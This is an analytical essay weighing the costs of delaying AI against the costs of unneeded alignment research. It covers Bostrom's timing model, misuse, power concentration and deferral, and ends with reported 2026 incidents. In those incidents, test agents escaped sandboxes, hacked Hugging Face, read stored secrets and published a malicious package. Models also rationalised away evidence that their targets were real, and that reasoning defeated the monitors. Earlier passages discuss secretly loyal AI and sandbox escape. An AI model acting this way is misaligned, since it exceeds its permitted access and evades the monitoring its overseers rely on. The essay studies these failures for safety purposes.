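Delaying the AI would also delay the benefits of any new medicines it makes possible, even if those medicines take years to test and distribute. If they reach full effect ten years after the AI arrives, an AI that comes a year later brings them to full effect a year later too. The delay causes as many deaths as it would if distribution were immediate, but the deaths happen later. Slow distribution reduces that number only if people can use the delay to prepare, for example by building clinics and trial networks whose absence would otherwise have held the medicines up.

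The formula is much more sensitive to the right-hand column of the table. Nobody knows whether advanced AI would prevent nearly all deaths, a tenth of them, or fewer.

### Bostrom's model of when to launch

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) developed the argument from deaths into a model in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. He asks when launching superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, would give people now alive the longest expected lives. He compares the decision to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient.

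His simplest version offers a choice between launching superintelligence now and never launching it. Without it, the average person has 40 years left. With it, he assumes that medicine could keep everyone's yearly risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If the launch kills everyone with probability x, launching gives a longer expected life whenever (1 − x) × 1,400 is greater than 40, which is true for any x below about 97%. If superintelligence adds only 20 years, making the total 60, the limit falls to 33%.

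The fuller version allows for waiting while safety research reduces the risk:

expected years = years lived while waiting + chance of surviving the wait × chance that the launch succeeds × 1,400

Every year of waiting makes the launch safer, but in the model 2.5% of people die during that year. The best moment to launch comes when the remaining risk has fallen to

(m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r)

where m₀ is the yearly death rate before launch (1/40), m₁ is the rate after a successful launch (1/1,400), and r is the rate at which safety work shrinks the risk. If the risk falls by 10% a year, r is about 0.105 and the answer is 19%. At that point another year of research would remove about two percentage points of risk, and about as many people would die waiting for it.

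The tables in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* give the best delay for many combinations, including these:

| Yearly fall in risk | Starting risk 1% | Starting risk 5% | Starting risk 20% | Starting risk 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | launch at once | launch at once | launch at once | launch at once |
| 10% | launch at once | launch at once | 8 months | 9.4 years |
| 50% | launch at once | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years |
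| 90% | launch at once | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years |

The easy case belongs in the first column or to the left of it, where waiting gains nothing. In the model, a year's delay would shorten the average person's expected life by about 34 years. If a successful launch raised life expectancy only to 60, the same delay would shorten it by about half a year. So the size of the regret depends almost entirely on the assumption about medicine.

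Some people's stated estimates of the risk fall in the 5% column. Transformer reports that in January 2026 David Dalrymple, a programme director at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, cut his estimate of the probability that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%, even if alignment makes no further progress. In Bostrom's model, the best choice is to launch immediately if waiting would bring no safety progress. If safety research could halve the risk every year, the best choice from a starting risk of 5% is to wait about seven months.

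In Bostrom's model, the best delay for a starting risk of 50% and safety progress of 10% a year is 9.4 years. It rises to 11.3 years if people discount future years at 3% a year, and falls to 6.7 if life after the launch is also twice as good. In all these versions, launching at once is best when the starting risk is 1%, unless safety research eliminates nearly all the risk within a year.

He also separates the time before the technology exists from a pause afterwards, when researchers can study the actual system and probably learn much faster. For many settings, the best plan is to develop quickly and then pause for some months or a few years before full deployment, which he sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". When he adds safety tests to the model, the best policy is to launch early if the system keeps passing and wait if it keeps failing. In the easy case, good tests would therefore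 shorten the unnecessary part of a pause.

### Problems with the model

The model's estimate of the harm from short delays is too high. It converts 40 years of remaining life into a constant death rate of 1 in 40, so 2.5% of people die every year from the start. With about 8 billion people alive, that would be 200 million deaths a year, more than three times Bostrom's own figure. Real death rates are low for most people now and rise as they age. With the actual rate of about 0.8%, the average person loses about 10 years of expected life from a year's delay in the easy case, instead of 34. The lower rate also strengthens the case for caution. If the risk starts at 5% and halves every year, the best delay rises from seven months to a little over two years. During a long wait, the population would age and the death rate would move closer to the model's 2.5%, so Bostrom's longest delays need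 less correction.

Another critic, Häggström, objects in *Full speed ahead!* that the model counts only people alive today, although Bostrom's earlier work did much to make the case for future generations. Bostrom says openly that he has left them for later work. In the comments on the paper's LessWrong version, a reply that is apparently his says he "would not argue that this is the correct stance". Häggström finds the postponement too convenient, because Bostrom chose which half of the question to publish first.

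Counting future people changes the result a great deal, because extinction would prevent all future lives, while a year's delay would take one year from a future that could be extremely long. Bostrom notes that his 2003 paper showed how even very long delays could be worthwhile on this view if they made extinction less likely. A reader of the new paper illustrated the difference by pointing out that, in Bostrom's basic model, a 20% chance that everyone dies is exactly as bad as the certain death of a fifth of humanity, even though the second disaster would leave people to carry on.

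Concern for the future can favour launching AGI sooner, because other dangers, such as wars and engineered pandemics, continue during a delay and can also end the long future that the critics want to protect. In *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, Binder (2021) weighed the one-off risk of launching against the risks that build up during a delay, and was surprised how easily an AI risk of a few percent "could turn out to be a rational gamble for humanity".

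Häggström also thinks that most people would reject even a 1% risk of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 in exchange for a life of 1,000 years. He wants a solid majority of the world's population to consent before anyone launches a superintelligence, and points out that Bostrom doesn't discuss consent. These are strong objections to risking other people's lives, but they do less to justify delay in the easy case, where a launch carries no such risk and people would still die waiting. The old and the sick lose most by waiting, and a majority vote could go against them.

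### The delays of 2026

The pauses that AI companies announced in 2026 were mostly short. Axios reported that OpenAI said in August it had paused, for two weeks, the training that prepares its latest models for release. The pause came after a July test in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI wrote in its post *Path to Astra* that its largest planned training run stayed on hold until 28 August. Anthropic wrote in its August post *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had halted outside tests of its models' hacking abilities and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. In late September, according to the Associated Press, OpenAI paused training of its latest models and said it would resume only once it was confident it had additional safeguards in place.

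Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has asked for a longer delay. In September he published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which calls on companies and governments to coordinate on the pace of development, and he has spoken of gaining "an extra year or two". Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that frontier development needs pacing, while Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that an industry-wide slowdown wasn't necessary.

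In the table above, a two-week delay results in up to 2.4 million deaths, but that figure is too high for OpenAI's pause. When one company stops and its rivals carry on, advanced AI is delayed by less than the length of the pause, and perhaps not at all. Bostrom estimates that a competitor would catch up with the leading company within a few months. Chips and algorithms also keep improving during a pause, so the company may progress faster afterwards and make up part of the lost time. Bostrom considers this a danger because sudden progress is harder to handle.

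A better reason not to count these pauses as regret is that basic measures have to be repaired when they fail, even if they are all that safety requires. OpenAI paused because its agents had escaped containment, which basic measures are supposed to prevent. If basic measures suffice, only time spent waiting for more than such repairs would be wasted.

A coordinated slowdown of a year or two would delay AI more than most security repairs would, because it would last much longer and hold back all the leading companies at once, so rivals would make up little of the lost time. If basic measures were already enough, and AI would eventually prevent a tenth of deaths, a two-year delay would mean about 12 million deaths that AI would have prevented. Some of that time might still be used to apply basic measures properly, and a slowdown could help with dangers other than misalignment. But a badly managed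 slowdown could do harm beyond the delay itself, and Bostrom lists many possibilities, including development moving to less careful countries or into military programmes.

### Which cost is larger

At $5,000 a life, the $900 million that might go to unneeded research in a year would save 180,000 people. If AI would prevent nearly all deaths, about as many people would die because of a one-day delay. If it would prevent a tenth of deaths, the delay would have to last about eleven days to cause that many. If a pause by one company also delays the world's AI by only a tenth of the pause's length, the pause would have to last about three and a half months before it led to more deaths than the research money would have prevented.

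If basic measures suffice, a coordinated slowdown of a year or more costs far more than all the alignment research, unless AI turns out to do very little for medicine. If AI could prevent a tenth of deaths, each year of delay would cost more than thirty times as much as the research. A pause of a few weeks at a single company may well cost less than the research, and part of it was useful.

A year's delay matters less to someone who gives great weight to future generations, but it still harms the people who die during that year. Anyone who doubts that AI will transform medicine should worry more about the wasted careers and grants than about the delay.

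For a foundation deciding how much to spend on advanced alignment research, the cost of unneeded work is largely separate from the cost of delay. Research grants don't stop anyone from training a model. They could slow AI by drawing away people who would otherwise have built it, but 600 people are few compared with the companies' workforces, and the research could also speed AI up by making its products more reliable. A funder who pays for research that nobody needed has mostly lost the money and the researchers' time. People who campaign for a long slowdown, or have the power to impose one, could have much more to regret.

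## Problems that remain when AI systems do what they are told

If basic measures suffice, the money and people that went into advanced alignment research could have gone into reducing dangers that obedient AI systems leave in place or make worse. In *Ten Levels of AI Alignment Difficulty*, Sammy Martin argues for this shift. Once an aligned system is powerful enough to transform the world, the risk that people misuse it is the same however hard it was to align. So the easier alignment is, the larger misuse is relative to other problems.

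The word "relatively" matters here, as an invented example shows. Suppose that misuse of aligned AI has a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe if misaligned AI hasn't already caused one. If misaligned AI has a 45% chance of causing a catastrophe first, misuse makes up about 6% of the total risk. If that chance is only 1%, misuse makes up about 83%. The risk from misuse rises only from 2.75% to 4.95%, so its share grows mainly because the risk from misaligned AI almost disappears.

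MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) give the fullest account of the remaining dangers in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*. They expect AI that can do research to speed up technological change so much that people face one hard-to-reverse decision after another. When a reader objected that an AI takeover would make the other problems irrelevant, Moorhouse compared a pessimist who gives takeover a 60% chance with an optimist who gives it 1%. Other things being equal, the pessimist should value work against takeover 60 times as highly as the optimist does, but should still value work on the other problems about 0.4 times as highly. Those problems matter only if there is no takeover, which the pessimist thinks is 40% likely and the optimist 99%.

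Someone who moves from 60% to 1% should therefore value the other work about two and a half times as much as before, and someone who started at 20% should value it only about a quarter more. Learning that alignment is easy greatly reduces the value of alignment research but only modestly raises the value of the alternatives. So if the alternatives deserve the money in the easy case, they probably deserved much of it already.

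Easy alignment may also cause trouble, because models that are easy to align may be easy to make malicious. In *Alignment is not solved* (2026), Jan Leike of Anthropic reports that simple changes to training are very effective at making a model behave better. He adds in a footnote that it is "also easy" to push the behaviour towards malice, and that an evil version of Anthropic's model Claude would be "pretty easy" to make. An ordinary customer cannot retrain Claude, but Anthropic's staff could, and so could a thief with a copy of the model. Anyone can retrain an open-weight model, because its developer has published it for download.

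### A small group takes power

Even a dictator needs soldiers, police and officials, who can refuse orders or change sides. MacAskill and Moorhouse worry that AI systems could do these jobs without ever refusing. The more reliably the systems obey, the more secure the dictator is, so progress on alignment can make this danger worse.

In Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better*, MacAskill draws on a study of AI-enabled coups by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar. They describe AI systems that are openly loyal to one leader instead of an institution, and systems that everybody trusts even though somebody has secretly trained them to be loyal to someone else. They also consider what happens if only a few people can use the systems best at strategy, hacking or designing weapons.

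A head start could also turn into dominance without a coup. If two economies grow at the same steady rate, the ratio of their sizes stays constant, but if their growth rates keep rising, the leader's proportional lead can grow. In an example from MacAskill and Moorhouse, two economies follow the same path, with size e^(t²) at time t, but one is a period ahead. The leader is then e^(2t+1) times as large as the other, which is about 20 times at t = 1 and about 150 times at t = 2.

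MacAskill's proposed defences include requiring AI systems to follow the law and refuse to help with coups, using several suppliers for military AI, and making security strict enough to limit what a company's senior executives can do. Most of this is ordinary security and access control, applied to the people at the top as well as to outsiders. Detecting that a system is secretly loyal to someone is harder, because it would behave well until that person needed it. Methods for detecting concealed goals are part of advanced alignment research, so some of that research would still be useful in the easy case, against people who misalign a system on purpose.

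### People lose influence gradually

Most people could also lose power without anyone seizing it, even if every AI system does what its owner asks. Suppose two firms sell the same product. One lets AI systems handle purchasing, prices and hiring, while the other waits for human managers to approve each decision. If the AI decides well, the first firm is faster and cheaper, and the second has to copy it or close. If the government then collects its revenue from automated companies instead of wages, it has less reason to care what workers want.

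This is one of Garriga-Alonso's main worries. He thinks markets have been "remarkably aligned so far" but fears what they will do in future. Martin expects a version of the problem at the harder end of the easy case, where systems honestly pursue crude targets such as raising a company's share price. Developers get the behaviour they trained for, but the target leaves out much of what people care about.

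If AI systems do what their owners want, competition would not take control from everybody. Owners could tell the systems to keep their owners in charge, which should cost little compared with what the systems earn. But this would do little for people who own nothing. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that if wages shrink as a share of income, most of the gains go to owners of capital and land, and ownership is already much more unequal than income.

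In the easy case, this is mostly a problem of wealth and power concentrating in fewer hands. That would probably happen more slowly and visibly than a coup, so voters would have some time to respond, as long as governments still depend on their votes.

### Pandemics and other misuse

The Black Death killed between a third and a half of Europe's population. MacAskill and Moorhouse warn that an engineered pathogen could spread faster, resist treatment and kill nearly everyone it infects, and that rapid progress would make such a pathogen cheaper and easier to build. They also worry about swarms of tiny armed drones and much larger nuclear arsenals. An effective missile defence could be dangerous too, because a country that had one might risk a first strike, and a rival might attack before the defence was ready.

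They want people to develop protective technologies early. Those for pandemics include germ-killing ultraviolet light in buildings, stocks of good protective equipment, and networks that detect new pathogens. These would also help against natural pandemics.

Garriga-Alonso is less worried about misuse in general. He thinks companies can defend against hackers by using software that rules out common kinds of error and by strictly isolating programs. He also expects that by the time AI matches people in every area, companies will very easily spot attempts to trick a model into breaking its rules. He wrote that language models "don't help bioterrorism much yet", but he lists bioterrorism as a threat to humanity's survival and wants faster work on defences.

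His view on hacking looks weaker since July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test. Better defences may well exist when an attack comes, but many companies will not have installed them. His statement about bioterrorism described models that are now old, so it is weak evidence of what later ones can do.

Some measures against misuse can also make it easier to seize power. A speaker in FAR.AI's *San Diego Alignment Workshop 2025 Opening Remarks* said that, for many risks, "we're only as safe as the least safe model", because criminals will choose whichever model is easiest to abuse. This is a reason to have fewer developers and watch them closely. But the speaker also welcomed the large number of developers because it prevents power from concentrating, and MacAskill and Moorhouse want many parties to have access to the best AI for the same reason. A funder who campaigns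 to shut down careless developers should therefore consider who will control the remaining ones.

### AI systems that may have experiences

Nobody knows what makes a system conscious, so companies may build huge numbers of AI systems without knowing whether any of them can suffer. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect commercial pressure to make this harder to tell. Customers will pay for companions and assistants that seem to have feelings, whether or not they do, while developers also gain from systems that deny being sentient and claim to enjoy serving people. In both cases, a system's statements about itself may reflect only what its developer found profitable.

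One comparison is with broiler chickens, which farmers have bred to grow about four times as fast as in the 1950s. An AI system that really prefers to serve might be better off than such a chicken, but whether it is acceptable to create a being with that preference is a separate moral question. Good alignment techniques make this question more pressing because they let developers choose what an AI system prefers.

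Giving AI systems rights also raises practical difficulties. If every running copy of a system had a vote, the systems that copied themselves fastest would win elections. MacAskill and Moorhouse add that rights could help misaligned systems take over by giving them a stronger starting position. But they say rights could also make a takeover less likely by giving the systems a legitimate way to get what they want. If alignment is easy, there is less risk that rights would help misaligned systems take over, so they are safer to grant.

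Garriga-Alonso, who shares this concern for digital minds, suggests looking for less coercive ways to do alignment. The stakes are harder to estimate here than for pandemics, because there may be no one to protect, but if AI systems do have experiences, they could soon outnumber people.

### Claims on space resources

Earth receives less than a billionth of the Sun's output, so if industry could expand into space, the first country or company to do so might become far richer and stronger than all the others without attacking anyone or making anyone poorer. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare this with Russia, whose territory grew about fifty-fold between the mid-1500s and 1900, partly because of better weapons. Russia is still powerful largely because of that land.

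The Outer Space Treaty does not settle which private uses of space resources are illegal, and MacAskill describes American policy as very permissive. He proposes agreements that would take effect only under certain conditions, such as when the space economy reaches 1% of the size of Earth's. He also suggests that any new space law include a clause making claims outside the solar system depend on international agreement. He thinks such a clause might be accepted without much resistance because so few people expect it to matter.

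All of this assumes that industry will grow extremely fast. If it doesn't, there will be decades to negotiate. The proposals are attractive mainly because they are cheap, and they would justify paying some lawyers and diplomats but not diverting a large part of the alignment budget.

### The character of AI systems

An AI system can follow instructions and still be a bad adviser. MacAskill compares a president whose advisers have good moral character with one surrounded by yes-men. If leaders rely on AI advice in a fast-moving crisis, he wants the AI to push back when they are acting badly. Garriga-Alonso similarly suggests giving models a more detailed version of human values, to avoid "a future of slop".

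MacAskill also cares about an AI system's values because a system with better values might treat people better if it took over. That reason applies in the hard case. In the easy case, his argument rests on the advice AI systems give, and the difficulty is whose judgement they should follow. A system that resists its user is following someone else's judgement of what is right, presumably its developer's. Many people would want a president's AI adviser to do this but would dislike it in their own.

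Companies already decide how their models behave, so work on that would continue without a foundation's help. But customers often like flattery, so a company that sells advice has a reason to supply it. Outside funders could do the most good by paying for research on when systems should disagree with their users, because the market is unlikely to reward that research.

### How the lists differ

Garriga-Alonso wrote his list for people who are ready to leave alignment. MacAskill and Moorhouse also want more people to work on other problems, but they consider AI takeover "much more neglected than it should be", so their list is not evidence that anyone should stop doing alignment research.

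Garriga-Alonso leaves out space but includes the loss of meaning people may feel when they no longer have work. He also includes factory farming, which kills more than 70 billion chickens a year. MacAskill and Moorhouse mention factory farming as an example of harm from earlier technology, but do not list it as a separate future challenge.

They include a development on their list of grand challenges if how people handle it changes the expected value of the future by at least 0.1%, on a scale from painless human extinction to the best civilisation possible. The threshold is low, and a problem that barely meets it could be hundreds of times less important than one of the most important, so a funder can learn little from the list alone about where to put the money.

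### Could aligned AI solve these problems later?

Deferral means leaving a problem to be solved later with the help of aligned AI systems. If deferral works, a funder who neglected all these problems in favour of alignment has lost little, because the same AI systems that made the alignment research unnecessary will also help solve the neglected problems.

We can calculate the effect on regret for the invented foundation described earlier. In the easy case, putting most of the money into other problems was worth 92, a balanced budget 88, and putting most of it into alignment 80. If these gaps come entirely from work on other problems, and aligned AI later recovers three quarters of each gap, the alignment-heavy budget is worth 89 in the easy case and its regret falls from 12 to 3. The values in the hard case don't change, because there is no aligned AI to help.

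With those values, the minimax regret choice changes from the balanced budget to the alignment-heavy one. This happens whenever aligned AI can recover more than a third of the loss. A foundation that uses probabilities should also lean further towards alignment, because the alignment-heavy budget now has the highest expected value whenever the probability of the easy case is below 0.8, rather than below 0.5 as before.

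Aligned AI could not make up for some losses, such as the people who die of malaria and the animals that die on farms before it arrives. Whether the other problems can wait for aligned AI depends on when the important decisions are made, how much time people have to make them, and who controls the AI.

### Decisions that close early

Some problems cannot be left for aligned superintelligence to solve, because they could become critical before it exists. A terrorist could use AI well short of superintelligence to engineer and release a pathogen, or a president could use an army automated with such AI to stage a coup. Even if a superintelligent adviser could later design an excellent constitution, the people who had lost power in the coup would have no way to adopt it.

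MacAskill and Moorhouse also discuss opportunities that disappear, such as the chance to set precedents. The first court ruling on whether an AI system can own property could shape many later ones, just as early legal and technical decisions still shape the internet. Other measures take years, such as reforming a slow institution or fitting buildings with ultraviolet lamps.

A less obvious opportunity is to agree to share the benefits of AI before anyone knows which country or company will lead. Each has a reason to accept such a deal while the outcome is uncertain. MacAskill argues that 80% of a very large pie is much better than an 80% chance of the whole pie and a 20% chance of nothing. Once a winner emerges, it has less reason to share, and even very good advice cannot restore the earlier uncertainty.

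Early action can be temporary and leave the final decision for later. MacAskill admits that nobody yet has the wisdom to decide which rights AI systems should have or how to divide space resources, and he recommends laws that expire unless legislators renew them. His model is Intelsat, the international project that built the first global satellite communications network. It began under interim agreements. Talks on permanent agreements started five years later, and those agreements came into force four years after that. Starting with temporary agreements helped persuade countries other than the United States to join.

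Arrangements like this deliberately defer the hard question to people who will know more, and the only work they require now is making sure those people can still change the answer. This costs much less than settling the ethics of digital minds in the next few years, so a funder could avoid much of the possible regret with a modest budget.

### Too little time

MacAskill and Moorhouse expect AI to bring about at least a century of technological progress in a decade, and they support this with a standard economic model of research:

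growth rate of technology = constant × (research effort)^0.75 ÷ (level of technology)^2.4

The power of 0.75 means that doubling the number of researchers less than doubles the rate of progress, because people duplicate each other's work. The formula divides by the level of technology because ideas get harder to find. For progress to be ten times as fast, research effort would first have to jump to 10^(1/0.75), or about 21.5, times its present level. It would then have to grow by 40% a year to keep up with the rising difficulty, reaching about 620 times its present level after ten years.

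In the scenario described as conservative, AI research effort grows fivefold every year once it has caught up with human effort. Over ten years it grows about ten-million-fold, far more than the model requires.

The argument is weakest in assuming that AI thinking can replace everything researchers do. Drug trials take time, and laboratories need equipment. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect better simulations and carefully chosen experiments to make up for much of this, but they also report a version of the model in which extra research effort helps less and less. In that version, a ten-million-fold increase in research effort produces growth of 19.6% a year, compared with about 15% for ten times today's pace. They accept that their case then "no longer seems clear", especially because this version leaves out the growing difficulty of finding ideas.

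If the forecast speed is right, people will have trouble keeping up even with excellent advice. At ten times the historical pace, the thirteen days of the Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours. AI could prepare the options in seconds, but legislatures would still need to debate them and voters to understand what they were voting on. If change is slower than forecast, there will be more time to use aligned AI on problems as they arise, and early neglect will matter less. A funder who doubts the economic model behind the forecast should therefore also expect less regret.

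### AI that serves whoever holds it

Aligned AI can help with a problem only if the people who control it want the problem solved, so even a perfectly obedient superintelligence will not help restore elections if a dictator controls it.

*Pausing AI Is the Best Answer to Post-Alignment Problems* argues that anyone who plans to leave moral questions until after superintelligence is built faces a dilemma. If nobody can change the superintelligence's values, mistakes will be permanent, so the moral questions need answers before anyone builds it. If it obeys the people in charge and lets them change its goals, they can take their time over those questions, but they could also use it to take over the world.

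A commenter replied that developers could take a middle course and build a system that refuses to help with a power grab but accepts changes to its values if many parties approve them through a legitimate process. The essayist doubts that anyone knows how to build this. Even a single fixed value, such as a ban on power grabs, would have to be right from the start.

The commenter is right that the two options don't cover every possibility. Companies already sell models that refuse some user requests but that the company can retrain. However, those refusals restrain only users. A system that also resisted its developer, and yielded only to a legitimate process, would need safeguards that basic measures don't supply. Someone who wants to rely on deferral therefore has a reason to keep funding some advanced alignment research even in the easy case.

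### Would value-aligned AI settle everything?

Another commenter on the same essay thinks the whole list reduces to one problem. If an AI system does what its principal would want after full reflection and with all the facts, and that person cares about animals, the system will find the best way to help them. The same goes for unemployment, misuse and the welfare of AI systems. Even someone with only an obedient system would eventually use it to build one like this, because a system that didn't have to keep asking for permission would win any conflict. On this view, the only remaining task is to make sure that "the right people are in the room" when somebody switches the system on.

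The argument is nearly true by definition, since it defines alignment to include the solution to every problem. Basic measures that make a system follow instructions fall far short of alignment in that sense. Another commenter questioned whether a superintelligence would be good at philosophy just because it was superhuman at other things. If it weren't, it could misjudge what its principal would want on reflection.

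The essay's author objects mainly to the last step, because the people who win a struggle for absolute power are likely to be those who want it most. The commenter largely agrees that this step would be hard, and compares it to getting the right candidate elected president when the stakes are extremely high. That leaves the serious problem that MacAskill and Moorhouse describe as the concentration of power. Someone who accepts the commenter's argument should spend nearly all the money on that problem.

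### The case for pausing

The pausing essay argues instead that if any one problem on the list could make the future go badly wrong, solving most of them isn't enough. It says a global pause on superintelligence would give people more time to work on all of them at once. The essay makes this case cautiously, and accepts that a pause might be so hard to achieve that working on individual problems is more cost-effective.

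In the easy case, if AI would eventually prevent a tenth of deaths, a year's pause would lead to about 6 million deaths that AI would have prevented, or roughly 0.08% of everyone alive. Counting only people alive today, the pause is worth it if it lowers the chance of a catastrophe that kills everyone by more than 0.08 percentage points. If AI would prevent nearly all deaths, the pause has to lower that chance by about 0.8 points. A year of serious work on pandemic defences might lower it that much, but a pause would not if governments did nothing with the time, and it does little by itself to make them act.

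The calculation fits the danger of dictatorship less well, because most people would survive a dictatorship and a pause could make one more likely. MacAskill also wants to slow the fastest period of AI progress, and thinks political leaders may agree, since an economy that doubles every six months would threaten their positions. But several of his methods depend on one country or project having a long lead, and he warns that this could leave a single group with enormous power. A pause in which all the leading developers stopped together, and other countries could verify it, would carry less of that danger but be harder to negotiate.

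One supporter of slowing down suggested waiting until AI can speed up work on these problems. Each month of delay would then achieve more. In the easy case this is the more attractive plan, because the systems helping during the pause could be trusted.

### Which problems most needed the money

A funder looking back from the easy case would most regret neglecting the problems that could not wait and that few other people were working on. The table ranks the six candidates by these two criteria. The ranking is a judgement, and where two problems are about equal, the one that could do more harm is higher.

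| Problem | Did early work matter? | Was anyone else doing it? |
|---|---|---|
| Seizure of power by a small group | Yes: a successful coup could prevent any later correction | Many people defend democracy, but few work on AI-enabled coups |
| Engineered pandemics | Yes: an attack could come early, and defences take years to build | Governments, health agencies and some AI funders |
| Treatment of AI systems | Partly: suffering can't be undone, but most rules can wait | Very few |
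| Claims on space resources | Partly: only if industry grows very fast | Almost nobody |
| Gradual loss of influence | Less: it is slower, and voters may be able to respond | Governments, unions and economists, though mostly for nearer problems |
| Character of AI systems | Less: developers can retrain their models | The AI companies |

Seizure of power comes first because aligned AI makes it easier, and because deferring to AI works only if the people who control the AI can be trusted. MacAskill says that the ways advanced AI could worsen the threat of autocracy are often neglected, although the threat in general is not. General support for democracy would therefore not have been enough.

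Pandemic defence has much more support than the study of AI welfare, so an extra million dollars would have added proportionally less to it. Pandemics still rank higher because the possible loss of life is so large. Hardly anyone works on space, but it ranks below both because a few well-placed specialists could do most of what is useful now.

Money could have moved between these fields much more easily than people. A researcher who looks for deception in AI systems could start looking for secret loyalties almost at once, but would be little use in drafting a space treaty or running a vaccine trial. The best alternative to alignment for such a researcher was probably the problem at the top of the table, which would have required only a fairly small change of job.

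## Sufficient measures that are not applied

Even in the easy case, a company may know how to make a system safe and still not do it, and the resulting disaster could be as bad as anything in the hard case.

### Two views of a careless world

Evan Hubinger of Anthropic thinks that if alignment is only about as hard as building a steam engine, developers are up to the challenge, though they could still fail. The steam-engine post argues that they are not up to it unless companies and governments start taking the danger more seriously.

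In one of the post's two stories, a company skips safety work it knows how to do because a competitor is close behind. The author adds that a chief executive who wants power might do the same. A cautious company in the lead would avoid this, but the author thinks no leading developer has credibly shown that it would do the right thing when the time came.

In the other scenario, methods that worked on one system fail on its stronger successor. Keeping the successor in a sandbox, a sealed computing environment, might not help, because the system could find a security flaw, persuade someone to let it out, or behave well until the company releases it.

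This disaster belongs with the hard case only if the company took every ordinary precaution. Those precautions might include scaling up in small steps, so that each system is only slightly stronger than one the company has already examined. A company in a race will be tempted to take bigger steps, and if it does, the disaster would also come from skipping a known precaution.

AI companies plan to use AI to help align later systems. The author objects that the methods are untried, the problem's difficulty is unknown, and everyone dies if the companies fail. Assuming that alignment is easy removes only the second of these worries. Even if alignment is easy and the methods carry over to superintelligence, the author's off-the-cuff estimate is a 10% chance that misaligned AI causes human extinction.

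Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of GiveWell, is more hopeful about a world that takes few precautions. In 2023 he described "success without dignity", in which people worried about AI takeover gain no more influence and make no surprising discoveries, yet the takeover never happens. He thinks systems of roughly human ability may be easy to align. Companies might make a lot of progress with simple checks, such as training AI "watchdogs" to argue that other systems are dangerous. Aligned systems could then greatly outnumber misaligned ones, and might find better alignment methods, produce evidence that persuades governments to act, or fix security holes faster than attackers can use them.

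Karnofsky expects the world to handle AI safety badly, with imperfect security and standards that companies can game, but flawed measures may still be enough to prevent disaster. He claims only that this kind of success has a better than 10% chance. He doesn't want anyone to relax, because he thinks any extra care improves the odds.

Both writers expect carelessness, but they disagree about whether one bad lapse would be fatal. If aligned systems can contain a misaligned one, the world can survive a few careless companies. If the first superintelligence to escape wins outright, every company near the front has to be careful. Researchers can publish a new method once for everybody, but each company has to apply it separately. If there are five such companies, and each independently has a 95% chance of applying the measures in full, there is only a 77% chance that all five do.

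### What failed in the tests of 2026

In 2026, several companies' models broke into real computer systems while the companies or their partners were testing the models' hacking abilities. The damage fell far short of a catastrophe, but the incidents are good evidence of how well leading developers apply the measures they already have.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how agents in its internal tests escaped their sandbox in July and broke into Hugging Face. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers. They also got into OpenAI's systems, where they could read 956 stored secrets.

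OpenAI had several warnings. In late May one of its teams saw agents using the internet without permission. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, and the staff on call decided that the test could continue. In early July the agents' activity caused a shared service to fail. The security team rebuilt it, and the tests resumed before the team understood what the agents had been doing. By 8 July the agents were using the internet again.

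Anthropic began reviewing its own records on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the breach. It found three incidents, the earliest of which had gone unnoticed for about three months. Rep. Casar's office wrote to Anthropic that nothing in the company's response suggested its own systems would ever have caught them. Anthropic later found a fourth, from January. In all four, the model was told during an outside partner's exercise that it had no internet access, but a connection was open by mistake. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 outside systems installed.

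The UK's AI Security Institute reported a separate incident in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions after the institute had deliberately given it internet access. Axios reports that Meta has also said its models hacked real systems during pre-release testing.

| Tests | Missing or faulty safeguard | What the company changed |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's internal tests | No monitoring of the agents' reasoning, no customer safeguards, unknown flaws in the sandbox | Monitoring for all tool-using training and tests of its stronger models, tighter isolation, clearer rules on who can stop a test |
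| Anthropic's tests at an outside partner | An internet connection open by mistake, with no live monitoring to catch it | Live monitoring that blocks escape attempts, a check of the isolation before every test, explicit limits in the instructions |
| The AI Security Institute's test of Mythos 5 | Customer safeguards deliberately off while the model had internet access | A rule that Anthropic and the tester first work out whether they can reliably halt a run that exceeds its limits |

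OpenAI also set a deadline for responding to the most serious alerts from its monitors. Staff should pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm. If the monitors had rated the alert as serious enough, a decision like the one on 27 June would have needed much better grounds under this rule.

### Carelessness, or a problem that care cannot fix

Much of this looks like carelessness, because the companies already had most of the safeguards they did not apply. OpenAI found that running its models with ChatGPT's usual instructions and controls could reduce their tendency to break into infrastructure during these tests more than a hundredfold. It also says its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. Anthropic believes proper isolation from the internet would have prevented all four of its incidents.

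These are the companies' own estimates, made afterwards. OpenAI's claim about monitoring is about the system it was running in late August, when its engineers already knew what to look for. Outsiders checked only part of its account. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked the research organisations METR and Redwood Research to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July. The warnings OpenAI missed in May and June, which matter most for judging how careful it was, came before that period.

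Other evidence suggests that more care would not have been enough. OpenAI had tested its sandbox, but the agents escaped through flaws that nobody knew about. CyberScoop reports that OpenAI concluded the escape was as much a failure of alignment as of security. *OpenAI Offers Straight Laced Postmortem* argues that the company is wrong to still treat the problem as mostly prosaic.

Anthropic changed its mind in a similar way. In July it described its incidents as closer to operational failures, but after a longer investigation it concluded that its models had also been reckless and had explained away evidence that the systems they were attacking were real. When Anthropic ran some of its new monitors over the old records, they missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning led them to the same false conclusion, that everything was a simulation. A second safeguard helps less if the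 same argument can defeat both.

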